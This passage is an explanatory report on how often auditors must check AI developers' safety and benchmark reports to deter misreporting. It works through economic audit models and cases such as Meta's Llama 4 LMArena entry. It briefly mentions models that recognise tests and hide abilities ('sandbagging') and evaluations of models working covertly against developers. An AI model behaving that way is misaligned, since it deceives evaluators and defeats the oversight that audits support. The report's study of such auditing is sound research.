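# Audit Frequency and Misreporting by AI Developers in Repeated Third-Party Evaluations

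## Who reports to whom, and how a report can be false

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, and for gaps in the safeguards around those abilities. They publish many of the results, usually in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. Customers, investors, insurers and governments rely on these results, and few of them could repeat the tests. An outside auditor can check a report, but each check requires money and expert time, so auditors check only some of them. Researchers who study audit frequency try to work out how often an auditor must check for a developer to do better by reporting honestly than falsely, and how the answer changes when the same auditor and developer face each other again with every new model.

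In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed third-party auditing as an alternative to developers assessing themselves. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that outsiders can weigh against evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defined the practice more fully. Auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Audit frequency mostly concerns the verification of claims.

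### The parties and the order of events

Economic models of auditing reduce the situation to a developer, an auditor and an audience, which may be the public or a regulator. Events run in a fixed order:

1. The developer tests its model. The true result is either "safe" or "unsafe".
2. The developer learns the result, and nobody outside the company does.
3. The developer reports "safe" or "unsafe". The audience acts on the report: customers buy, or a regulator lets the release go ahead.
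4. The auditor sees the report and decides whether to audit it.
5. If the report is false, an audit may expose it, and the developer then pays a penalty.

When the developer builds its next model, the sequence starts again.

Developers describe much the same order. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which covers practice at the large AI companies in that industry body, internal teams typically assess first what a model can do and then how well the mitigations work. Outside assessors may confirm or add to either stage. In practice the steps blur, because outside evaluators often test in the last days before a release, when the public report does not yet exist. This matters little for the incentive to misreport, which arises as soon as the developer knows its own result and still has to decide what to publish.

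In 2026 the outside bodies that examine frontier developers are mainly nonprofits and specialist firms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September. The same month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI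 and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Governments also have their own institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops shared methods of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

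Only part of this work is auditing in the sense of the five steps. Transluce's task comes closest, since it starts from evaluations OpenAI has already run. An evaluator that brings its own tests produces valuable new evidence about a model, but may never compare that evidence with a particular sentence in a system card. The access also has limits. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers called the scope of OpenAI's programme very narrow, and OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

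### What counts as misreporting after the fact

A developer misreports after the fact when it knows the true result of an evaluation but states a different one or hides the true one. The report must also lead a reader who takes it at face value to believe something other than the true result.

Economists call this problem "ex post moral hazard" or "costly state verification". Moral hazard is the temptation to act against another party's interest when that party cannot see the act. It is "ex post" (Latin for "afterwards") when the temptation comes after the event, as when a driver with a scratched door claims for a crushed one. (Health economists use the same phrase for the extra treatment that insured patients consume once they are ill.) In costly state verification, the "state" is a fact that only one side knows, here the true test result, and the other side has to pay to verify it. The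 classic models assume that an audit always reveals the truth, which is optimistic for AI audits.

According to the short literature review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), such models show when it is best to audit at random and to let the chance of an audit depend on what the report says. A developer gains nothing by calling a safe model unsafe, so the auditor can limit its audits to reports of "safe". *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) uses the same structure for people who apply for state benefits. Each applicant knows their own assets, the agency can check only a fraction of claims, and applicants know its audit policy when they decide whether to lie. The model fits an AI developer fairly well if a test result replaces the applicant's assets.

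Several other failures can also leave the public with a wrong idea of a model, and they call for different remedies.

A developer may spend too little on safeguards, or run tests too weak to find anything, and then truthfully report that it found nothing. Economists call this hidden lack of effort *ex ante* moral hazard, because it comes before the result. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor that chooses how much to do to reduce harm, and finds the smallest increase in auditing that makes the vendor prefer the socially best amount. The auditor in this case has to establish how hard the vendor tried. Auditing for misreporting is usually easier, because the auditor only has to compare a report with a result that already exists.

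Training a model to the test also happens early. The developer accurately reports a real score, but it no longer measures what readers think it does. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) analyses a related strategy, in which a developer who knows where the auditor will look least closely lets failures collect there. More frequent audits of the same kind would not help, since each would confirm the published score.

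An honest error can look the same as a lie to an outsider. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, changed how it marked multiple-choice tests so that an answer phrased as "The best answer is A" would count. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the change raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43. The earlier marking was an honest mistake, and it had hurt the developer. But an auditor who repeats a test and gets a score seven points away from the published one learns only that the two differ. Proof that the developer knew the published score was wrong is usually found in internal messages and logs.

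The last of these failures starts in the model. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass. If a model hides an ability in this way, which researchers call "sandbagging", the developer may sincerely report a wrong result. But a developer that has good evidence of sandbagging and reports a clean result anyway knows that the result does not mean what the report implies.

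### Hard cases

Few real disputes involve an invented number. Most concern a true number in misleading company, and the definition has to cope with those.

**Testing one model and releasing another.** LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place LMArena score of 1417. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the entry was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, as Meta's fine print disclosed, and that the public could not get that version. The Decoder noted that the standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company experiments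 with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions, and nothing in the Maverick episode confirms that rumour.

On the definition above, Meta's headline claim was a misreport, though Meta partly corrected it by disclosing the difference in the fine print of its own documents. The 1417 was a genuine score, and The Verge found no explicit breach of LMArena's rules. But a reader of the announcement would have taken the figure to describe the model on offer, and Meta was in a position to know that it did not. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models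 for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he was speaking as a senior colleague, not as someone who ran the tests.

LeCun described the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as "really upset" about the affair, which suggests that not everyone at the top had known. Economic models treat a developer as a single agent that knows its result, but in a company one team may know the result while another writes the announcement.

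A developer may also innocently update a model after an honest test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The original report was true, but the developer begins misreporting if it learns that the new version would fail and keeps citing the old result.

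A developer can mislead readers by running a test many times and reporting only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test 20% of the time by luck. A developer that runs the test ten times will see at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it publishes only that pass, the report gives the false impression that the model is safe, even though the published result is real.

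Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that something like this had happened on LMArena. They found that some companies could test many private variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Their central point is that a measured score depends on both quality and luck, so the expected maximum of several scores is higher than the expected value of any one of them. To test this on LMArena, they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

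LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and maintained that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

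The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures cannot come from the same assumptions. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9, so the two figures imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena's complaint that Singh and colleagues picked the spread arbitrarily therefore has some merit. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

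Part of the disagreement comes from confusing real differences between variants with luck. If the variants really differ, the developer that picks the best one gets a better model for that test, and the score is deserved as long as the developer releases that model. Only the part of the score that came from luck is false, and new votes gradually remove it. A safety test that a developer runs once before release gets no new votes, so the luck stays in the published result. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, objected to LMArena's defence for a different reason. He argued that even when the published score is real, readers could have used the unpublished scores to judge how reliably a company builds good models.

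Under this definition, a developer can choose among variants without misreporting, but it misreports if it has seen the other scores and presents the chosen one as typical. One sentence stating the number of runs would resolve most cases.

**Changing the test settings between models.** System cards often list a new model's score beside an older one's even though the test conditions have changed. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems. Anthropic ran 489 of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 and removed the tool. It later averaged the results of 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 trials for Opus 4.6, and also turned on reasoning mode for Opus 4.6. OpenAI, from o3-mini onward, reported on a subset of 477 problems. A score of 70% on those 477 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how the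 model would have done on the other 23, and competing models' scores often differ by less than that.

Companies disclose many of these choices in footnotes. OpenAI, for example, warned readers of one chart of mathematics results not to compare scores achieved with tools to scores achieved without them. Changes also often have mundane reasons. If the infrastructure fails and spoils several trials in the week of a launch, a team may average over the rest. A change of settings becomes misreporting when the developer has seen both results and picks the settings because they gave the better one, or when it draws a comparison that it knows the settings do not support. The published numbers look the same either way, so an auditor needs the record of what the developer ran.

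A developer can misreport by leaving out a bad result. For example, it might run five safety tests, fail one and publish only the four it passed. If it had announced all five beforehand, readers can notice the gap and ask about it. But if nobody outside knew of the fifth test, the four passes look like a clean record. Hiding a known result this way clearly meets the definition, and it is hard to catch because an auditor who repeats the four published tests will find them all accurate.

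In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation reports give readers little context. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully each covered nine kinds of context, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored 0.35 on the access and resources evaluators had, and 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure rather than honesty, so they do not show that any developer suppressed a finding. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

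**Redaction.** Some details of a safety test could help an attacker, and others are trade secrets. Staufer and colleagues regard redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect them. A visible redaction is generally not a misreport because, unlike with a silent omission, readers can see that something is missing. It is a misreport if it removes the reason for doubting a conclusion but keeps the conclusion. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version.

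### The running example and its vocabulary

To make the later arithmetic easier to follow, this report uses one set of round numbers for a fictional developer. They are not estimates for any real developer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Gain from reporting "safe" when the true result is "unsafe" | $20m |
| F | Penalty: what the developer loses at once when an audit exposes the false report | $100m |
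| d | Detection rate: the probability that an audit of a false report exposes it | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of one audit to the auditor | $2m |
| a | Audit rate: the probability that the auditor audits a given report | varies |
| δ | Discount factor: the weight of the next period relative to this one | varies |

The gain might be the revenue from releasing a model now instead of spending months on repairs. The developer keeps this gain even if an audit later exposes the lie. F, which need not be a fine, covers everything the developer then loses, including any revenue it has to give back. After Llama 4, Meta's standing among AI researchers fell, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026), and the company released no new language model for a year. It is hard to judge how much of that was due to the leaderboard entry, since the models also did poorly on independent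 tests.

A developer considering a false report faces a *probability-weighted loss*, also called an expected loss, which is the $100m penalty (F) times the chance of paying it. The developer pays only if the auditor checks the report and detects the lie, so the chance is a × d and the expected loss is a × d × F. With 100 false reports and an audit rate of 0.1, the auditor checks about 10 and exposes about 8, so the penalties total about $800m, or $8m per false report. Each lie earns $20m, so the developer gains $12m per lie on average. At an audit rate of 0.5, the expected loss rises to $40m and the developer loses $20m per lie on average. This arithmetic assumes that the developer cares only about averages. A small company that a $100m loss would bankrupt has more reason to be careful than the average suggests.

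A *strategy* is a party's full plan for what to do in each situation it might face. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. If the auditor never audits, the developer lies whenever the result is bad, and an auditor that wants to catch lies would then start auditing. If the auditor audits every report, the developer is honest, and the auditor is tempted to stop because it is paying $2m each time to confirm a true statement. Neither situation is an equilibrium. In games like this, each party's equilibrium strategy is typically a *mixed strategy*, which means it involves chance. The auditor audits with some probability, and the developer lies with some probability. An auditor can avoid the temptation to stop auditing if it has *commitment*, the ability to fix a policy in advance and keep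 to it when auditing no longer seems worth the money.

When the parties meet repeatedly, they also consider future money, which people and companies generally value less than money today. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a loss of $100m at the next release weighs as much as a loss of $90m now, and the same loss two releases away weighs as much as $81m. In AI, the discount factor must also account for the chance that the relationship ends because the developer fails, merges or changes auditors. A party's *continuation value* is the discounted value of what it expects from the rest of the relationship. If a good record were worth $10m to the developer at every future release, with no end date, the developer's continuation value would be 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or $90m. A developer that forfeits its record by lying loses that sum on top of F.

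The auditor may also be unsure what type of developer it is auditing. Models of repeated auditing often include some developers that always report honestly, even when misreporting would benefit them, and others that report honestly only when it is in their interest. The second type is called a *strategic developer*. A developer's *reputation* is the probability the auditor currently assigns to it being the always-honest type, and this can rise or fall after each audit.

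## How often to audit when each report stands alone

In the simplest case, one developer submits one report and the parties have no later dealings, so lost future business is not a factor. The auditor can commit to an audit rate.

Suppose the fictional developer has just learned that its model is unsafe. It has no reason to lie if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ a × d × F.

Dividing both sides by d × F gives the lowest audit rate that is enough:

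a* = g / (d × F) = 20 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.25.

So the auditor has to check one "safe" report in four. At exactly 25%, the developer is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly, so a careful auditor checks slightly more than that.

The reasoning goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it brings more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Catching them costs money, so Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit.

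| Change to the running example | Lowest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Gain doubles to $40m | 50% |
| Detection rate halves to 0.4 | 50% |
| Penalty doubles to $200m | 12.5% |
| Penalty falls to $50m | 50% |
| Penalty falls to $20m | 125%, which is impossible |

Deterrence depends only on the product of a, d and F, so a 10% rise in any of them has the same effect. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience tend to think the chance of conviction deters more than the punishment does. That would follow if offenders enjoyed risk, since they would then prefer a small chance of a large loss to a larger chance of a small one.

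The formula does not include the cost of an audit or the share of models that are unsafe. These determine how much it costs to keep developers honest and whether that is worth the money. If 10 of 100 models are unsafe and every developer is honest, the auditor receives 90 "safe" reports, audits 22 or 23 of them, spends about $45m and finds no lies. Anyone who judged the programme by the number of lies it uncovered would shut it down, and developers would then start lying. The formula assumes that the auditor is committed to auditing even when it finds no lies, but real auditors may not be.

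### When the penalty has a ceiling

Since doubling the penalty F halves the audits, an auditor free to set any penalty would choose an enormous one and hardly ever audit. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, ruled this out by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own. They also noted that the law limits penalties, since courts would stop a manager from torturing a subordinate who hides profits. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, added that punishment can hurt the punisher. In their example, a hospital audits how its staff use patients' records, and heavy fines make it a fearful and less productive place to work. Such an auditor chooses the penalty and the audit rate together, and may prefer more audits to harsher fines.

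If the ceiling is low enough, the formula gives an audit rate above 100%. With F at $20m, a developer that is certain to be audited gains $20m by lying and expects to lose only $16m. When F is below g/d, which is $25m here, no audit rate is enough, and the auditor has to change something other than frequency. Better tests raise d, but in this example even a perfect audit would only make the developer indifferent between lying and reporting honestly. It works better to make an exposed developer also forfeit the $20m it gained, which raises F to $40m and lowers the required audit rate to 62.5%.

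Some penalties grow with the offence. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* cites China's export-control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. When F is a multiple of g, the gain cancels out of the formula, so the auditor does not need to estimate a figure that only the developer knows. A fine of five times the gain requires an audit rate of 1/(5 × 0.8), or 25%, whether the lie is worth $20m or $2bn. If the fine is fixed, the required rate depends on the gain. A $100m penalty deters a $20m lie at an audit rate of 25%, but it cannot deter a $90m lie even if the auditor checks every report.

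### Which reports to audit

No developer wants to call a safe model unsafe, so auditing "unsafe" reports neither catches nor deters lies. The auditor can stop checking them without changing any developer's behaviour, and spend the money on checking "safe" reports instead. Border and Sobel proved more generally that, in an efficient scheme, the auditor never checks a report that nobody in a different position would want to make.

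Which reports an auditor should check depends on what the reporter gains by misreporting. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) began the theory of costly state verification. In its model, a firm takes money from an investor, and only the firm sees what its project earned unless the investor pays to find out. The firm gains by understating its earnings, so the investor checks reports of low earnings. Townsend first assumed that each report either always or never triggers an audit, and found that the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum if it can, and the investor inspects its accounts only when it says it cannot. Tax offices have the same reason to look hardest at low reported incomes. AI developers gain from favorable reports, so those are the ones the auditor checks. If some developers stood to gain by exaggerating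 a model's dangers, for instance to impress investors with its power, the auditor would have to check reports of danger too.

### Why random audits beat certain ones

Townsend then showed that an audit rate of 100% is wasteful. If an audit is certain, a firm that falsely claims to have little money ends up with nothing, while an honest firm keeps something. The firm therefore strictly prefers honesty and would still prefer it if audits were slightly less likely, so the investor can save money by auditing less often. Townsend called this a major criticism of the schemes in the rest of the paper, which did not allow random audits. In the running example, an auditor that checks every "safe" report threatens an expected loss of $80m to deter a gain of $20m. Cutting the rate to 25% keeps developers honest and saves $1.5m per report.

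The auditor must also choose reports unpredictably. If it announces which of four developers' reports it will check, the average audit rate is 25%, but the other three developers know they can lie without being caught. Drawing the report by lot after all four have arrived deters all four developers with the same number of audits.

Border and Sobel worked out how random audits should vary across reports. They studied a "principal" who collects payments from people whose wealth it cannot see. The principal may be a tax office or, in the case behind the paper's title, a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. In their numerical example a taxpayer owns 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an audit costs 1 unit. This scheme raises the most money after audit costs:

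| Reported wealth | Tax | Chance of an audit | Tax if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | no audit |

A taxpayer caught lying by an audit loses everything. Someone who owns 3 units and reports all 3 keeps 0.8. Claiming to own 2 gives an 80% chance of keeping 1 unit, and claiming to own 1 gives a 40% chance of keeping 2. Both lies are worth 0.8 on average, so neither is better than telling the truth. The lowest report must be audited most often because a taxpayer who gets away with it saves the most.

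The oddest entry in the table is the zero, which means that a taxpayer with 2 units who passes an audit gets the whole tax back. The principal charges more at first and returns the money if an audit confirms the report, so honest taxpayers pay the same on average. Liars pay the higher charge if they aren't audited and never receive the refund. This makes lying less attractive, so the principal can audit less often.

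An auditor could do the same with AI developers by taking a deposit. Suppose every developer that reports "safe" pays $10m, the auditor checks 15% of these reports, and a developer that passes an audit receives about $67m. An honest developer breaks even on the deposit on average, since 15% of $67m is about $10m. A lying developer gains $20m from the release, pays the $10m deposit, expects to lose $12m in penalties, and expects to receive about $2m from audits that miss the lie. Its expected gain from lying is therefore about zero, so the auditor needs to check only 15% of reports instead of the 25% needed without a deposit.

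The drawback is that 85% of honest developers lose $10m each time, and a false alarm would cost an honest developer a large refund. Larger rewards would allow still fewer audits, but Border and Sobel found that without a limit on rewards there may be no best scheme, because a larger reward with a smaller chance of an audit is always slightly better. They capped rewards for this reason, and because nobody would believe a promise of unlimited ones. They also discussed taxpayers who dislike risk, a case that Mookherjee and Png studied in detail. Random audits and rewards for passing are still part of the best scheme in that case, but large swings in payment hurt these taxpayers, so it is no longer generally best to push taxes and refunds to their limits.

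### When the auditor can plan on the truth

Border and Sobel searched only among schemes in which everyone reports truthfully. The "revelation principle" justifies this, because it shows that a truthful scheme can achieve anything that a scheme with lies can. Suppose that under some scheme every developer with a middling result calls it good. The auditor could write new rules that treat a report of "middling" exactly as the old rules treated "good". Developers would then have no reason to lie, and the outcome would be the same for everyone.

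This argument assumes that the auditor can commit to an audit policy, since an auditor that expects only honest reports is tempted to stop checking them. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that random audit policies are especially hard to enforce, because outsiders can hardly tell whether the auditor audited with the announced probability. They also cannot see how thoroughly it checked. Without commitment, the revelation principle no longer applies, and economists have had to restrict the kinds of contract they consider.

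The principle also requires that whoever writes the rules controls how much the reporting party gains from each report. Unlike a tax office, an AI auditor mostly lacks this control, because customers and investors decide what a "safe" report is worth. The auditor therefore cannot ensure that a developer gains as much from a "middling" report as it previously did from a "good" one.

The revelation principle ordinarily also assumes that everyone can make every report. Border and Sobel had to adapt it because a poor taxpayer cannot pay a rich one's tax. Something similar holds for AI developers that have to attach evidence, since a developer whose model failed would have to forge the complete test logs that one whose model passed could supply. This helps the auditor by making false reports harder to produce.

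Finally, the theory assumes both that the developer is a single agent that knows its result and that audits do not affect the result. In practice, a developer that expects an audit may fix its model, but it may also run fewer tests so that it has no bad result to hide. Border and Sobel excluded such responses by assuming that taxpayers' wealth does not depend on the tax scheme.

### Several possible results

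When the auditor cannot change what agents receive for their reports, preventing every false report may take more auditing than it is worth. Das, Yu and Zhang analyse this case in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, each agent in a large population is in one of m states, ranked from worst to best. The auditor knows how common each state is, but not which state each agent is in. An agent that reports state k receives pay(k), which is higher for better states. The auditor commits to an audit rate p(k) for each report. If an audit shows that the report is false, the agent loses pen(k), which is at least as large as pay(k). The audit does not have to establish the true state, which suits AI because a repeated test may contradict a published score without establishing the correct one.

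An honest agent in state i receives pay(i). An agent that falsely reports k expects

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k).

The agent's true state does not appear in this expression, so the same lie is best for every agent who lies. Agents report truthfully when doing so gives them a higher payoff than that lie, and tell the lie when the truth would give them less.

Suppose a safety test produces one of three grades. A model graded red earns its developer $10m, an amber one $30m and a green one $50m. An audit costs $2m, and a false report that the auditor checks costs the developer $80m on average (0.8 × $100m). Of 100 developers, 10 truly have a red model, 30 amber and 60 green. The public suffers $3m of harm when a red model passes as amber or an amber one passes as green, and $10m when a red one passes as green. The auditor wants to minimize the total of harm and audit costs.

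To make everyone honest, the auditor has to push the value of every lie down to $10m, which is what a red developer gets by telling the truth. A false amber is worth 30 − 80 × p(amber), so the rate for amber is (30 − 10)/80, or 25%. The rate for green is (50 − 10)/80, or 50%. Green needs twice as many audits because a red developer gains $40m by claiming it. The auditor could also settle for less:

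| Who lies | Amber audit rate | Green audit rate | Audits | Audit cost | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 50% | 37.5 | $75m | $0 | $75m |
| Red claims amber | 0% | 25% | 15 | $30m | $30m | $60m |
| Red claims green | just above 0% | 25% | 17.5 | $35m | $100m | $135m |
| Red and amber claim green | 0% | 0% | 0 | $0 | $190m | $190m |

The cheapest policy tolerates ten false reports. It stops being the cheapest once a red model passing as amber does more than $4.5m of harm, and a false report about a model's hacking or weapons-related abilities could easily do far more. The best policy also depends on the mix of developers. With 98 green developers, one amber and one red, enforcing full honesty would cost $98.5m and prevent $13m of harm. Das, Yu and Zhang found the same pattern in simulations with three states, where enforcing honesty was best when most agents were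 in the lowest state and letting everyone claim the highest state was best when most were already in it.

Their algorithm, SuccinctSearch, does roughly what the table does. For each pair of a lowest honest state and a preferred lie, it calculates the audit rates that produce that pattern, then keeps the pair with the best outcome. Many audit rates can support the same pattern, but the auditor's payoff changes linearly between the lowest and the highest of them, so the algorithm tests only those two. For m states the running time grows with m², which is manageable even for hundreds of states. When the auditor does not know how common each state is, a learning version can try the candidate policies over many rounds and favour those that did well. Its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The agents in that version respond to the current policy and do not think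 ahead.

Das, Yu and Zhang assume that agents who are indifferent between several reports choose the one that is worst for the auditor, so auditing at exactly the break-even rate is risky. In one of their examples with two states, the break-even rate is also 25%. At exactly 25%, the auditor can count on a payoff of only 0.25, because everyone in the low state may lie. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff is close to 1.875. No single rate is best, since the auditor can always do slightly better by lowering the rate closer to 25% without reaching it. In practice, the auditor picks a rate slightly above 25% and loses almost nothing.

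**Fixed and adaptive policies.** A fixed policy sets the audit rates before any reports arrive. An adaptive policy sets them after the auditor has seen the whole batch, so the auditor can audit green reports more heavily if 80 developers claim green when it expected 60. The adjustment does not depend on past audits. Das, Yu and Zhang proved that when each audit has a price, this flexibility does not help the auditor if two conditions hold. Penalties must rise no faster, in percentage terms, than payoffs from one report to the next, and each agent must be too small to affect the overall distribution of reports. The second condition fails for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a single false report visibly changes the distribution, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive audits there.

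**A hard budget.** If the auditor has a fixed number of audits, more false claims of green lower the audit rate and make lying more profitable. Suppose the auditor has 20 audits for the 100 developers above and uses them all on developers that claim green. If only the 60 truly green developers claim green, the audit rate is 33% and a false green is worth about $23m. Amber developers stay honest, and red ones prefer to claim amber, which the auditor doesn't check. But if all 100 claim green, the rate falls to 20% and a false green is worth $34m. That is more than amber or red developers get by being honest, so they all claim green. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same policy.

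Das, Yu and Zhang calculated how many audits rule out the bad equilibrium. The auditor needs more than n × β, where n is the number of agents and

β = (pay(best) − pay(second best)) / pen(best).

In the example, β is (50 − 30)/80, or 25%, so the auditor needs more than 25 audits. The second-best developers gain least from claiming green, the top grade, so if the budget cannot deter even them when everyone lies, no allocation can. Below that number, the auditor's best option is to spend every audit on developers that claim green. Above it, the auditor can threaten to concentrate audits on green whenever too many developers claim it, and this threat is enough to keep them from all lying. A budget that looks sufficient when everyone reports honestly may therefore be too small to bring about honest reporting.

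### Spreading a fixed budget over several tests

A developer that reports on many tests can choose which result to falsify, and it will look for the one where audits are least likely. In the model of Blocki and colleagues, the auditor can check one of n targets and announces the probability of checking each. The offender then picks the target that suits it best. When the auditor sets the probabilities optimally, every target it might check is equally attractive to the offender. For example, suppose a false cybersecurity result is worth $20m to a developer and a false biology result $60m, and being audited on a false result costs $80m on average. If the auditor checks each with probability 50%, the false biology result is still worth $20m on average. If it checks cybersecurity with probability 25% and biology with probability 75%, the developer gains nothing on average from falsifying either.

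Developers can also respond to audits by changing where they direct their safety work. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson give the auditor statistics on several kinds of harm, with noise added to protect the people in the data. A limited "privacy budget" determines how accurate each statistic can be. The auditor decides how much of this budget, and how many of its follow-up investigation staff, to assign to each harm. The developer sees these decisions and puts more work into reducing the harms that the auditor can see best.

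In Burnat and Davidson's example, three harms start out equally large, but the first matters three times as much to society. Splitting follow-up capacity and the privacy budget evenly leaves about 84% of each harm in place. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of the capacity and 80% of the budget, 69% of that harm remains and 95% of each of the other two. The measure they chose to minimise gives extra weight to poorly observed harm, and this allocation lowers it by 17%. Total harm weighted by importance falls by only about 5%, so most of the improvement comes from observing the harm better.

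In the example, it is better to concentrate accuracy on the harms that matter most, but the size of a harm alone is a poor guide. When two harms are equally large and important, an even split can still be wrong if one is easier to measure. That harm is already well observed, so moving some accuracy to the other improves the result. These numbers all come from simulated audits, and nobody has tested whether real developers shift their work in this way.

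*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies people who fake information to pass an automated decision, such as a loan application. Each item they can fake has its own detection probability. An applicant won't fake an item if its detection probability times the loss from being caught is at least what faking saves. This is the honesty condition again, with a × d as the detection probability. In one example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, faking an income costs 0.3, faking an asset statement costs 0.2, and being caught costs a further 2. With 5% detection on both fakes, faking the asset statement has the lowest expected cost, 0.3, so the applicant does that. With 40% detection, the expected cost is 1.0 for faking the asset statement and 1.1 for faking the income, so the applicant earns the credential.

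If applicants differ in what they lose when caught, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose but not the rest. In the running example, a 25% rate deters every developer that would lose at least $100m, but deterring a start-up with only $40m at stake would require a rate of 62.5%. Deterring the last few may cost more than it is worth, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that some remaining dishonesty does not mean the audits have failed. When the auditor can set a different rate for each channel, it should spend the next dollar on the channel where a small increase in the rate would change the most valuable decisions. That need not be the channel with the largest lies, because a small increase there may deter nobody.

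These rules assume that each applicant has one channel worth faking. If an applicant can fake any of several, auditing one only leads it to fake another. Suppose there are three tests and three developers, and each developer can profitably falsify a different pair of tests. Deterring a developer takes an audit rate of 50% on both tests in its pair, and the auditor can do only one audit in total. Spreading that audit evenly gives each test a rate of 33% and deters nobody, while splitting it between two tests deters one developer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that finding the best way to allocate audits is NP-hard when there are many tests and a hard cap on audits, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A fast method exists if the auditor can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price and wants only to deter lies.

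## Audits that miss false reports or accuse honest developers

In the running example, an audit misses a false report 20% of the time. An audit can also accuse a developer whose report was true, which the calculations so far have ignored. Suppose the false-alarm rate f, the probability that an audit finds an honest report false, is 5%.

The fictional developer again has an unsafe model, and it wants to publish a "safe" report. It can lie now, or it can spend $20m on repairs and then report "safe" truthfully. Lying saves the $20m (g) but brings an expected loss of a × d × F. The honest course has an expected loss too, a × f × F, because the auditor may check the true report and get it wrong. Honesty pays if the gain is no larger than the difference between the two losses:

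g ≤ a(d − f)F.

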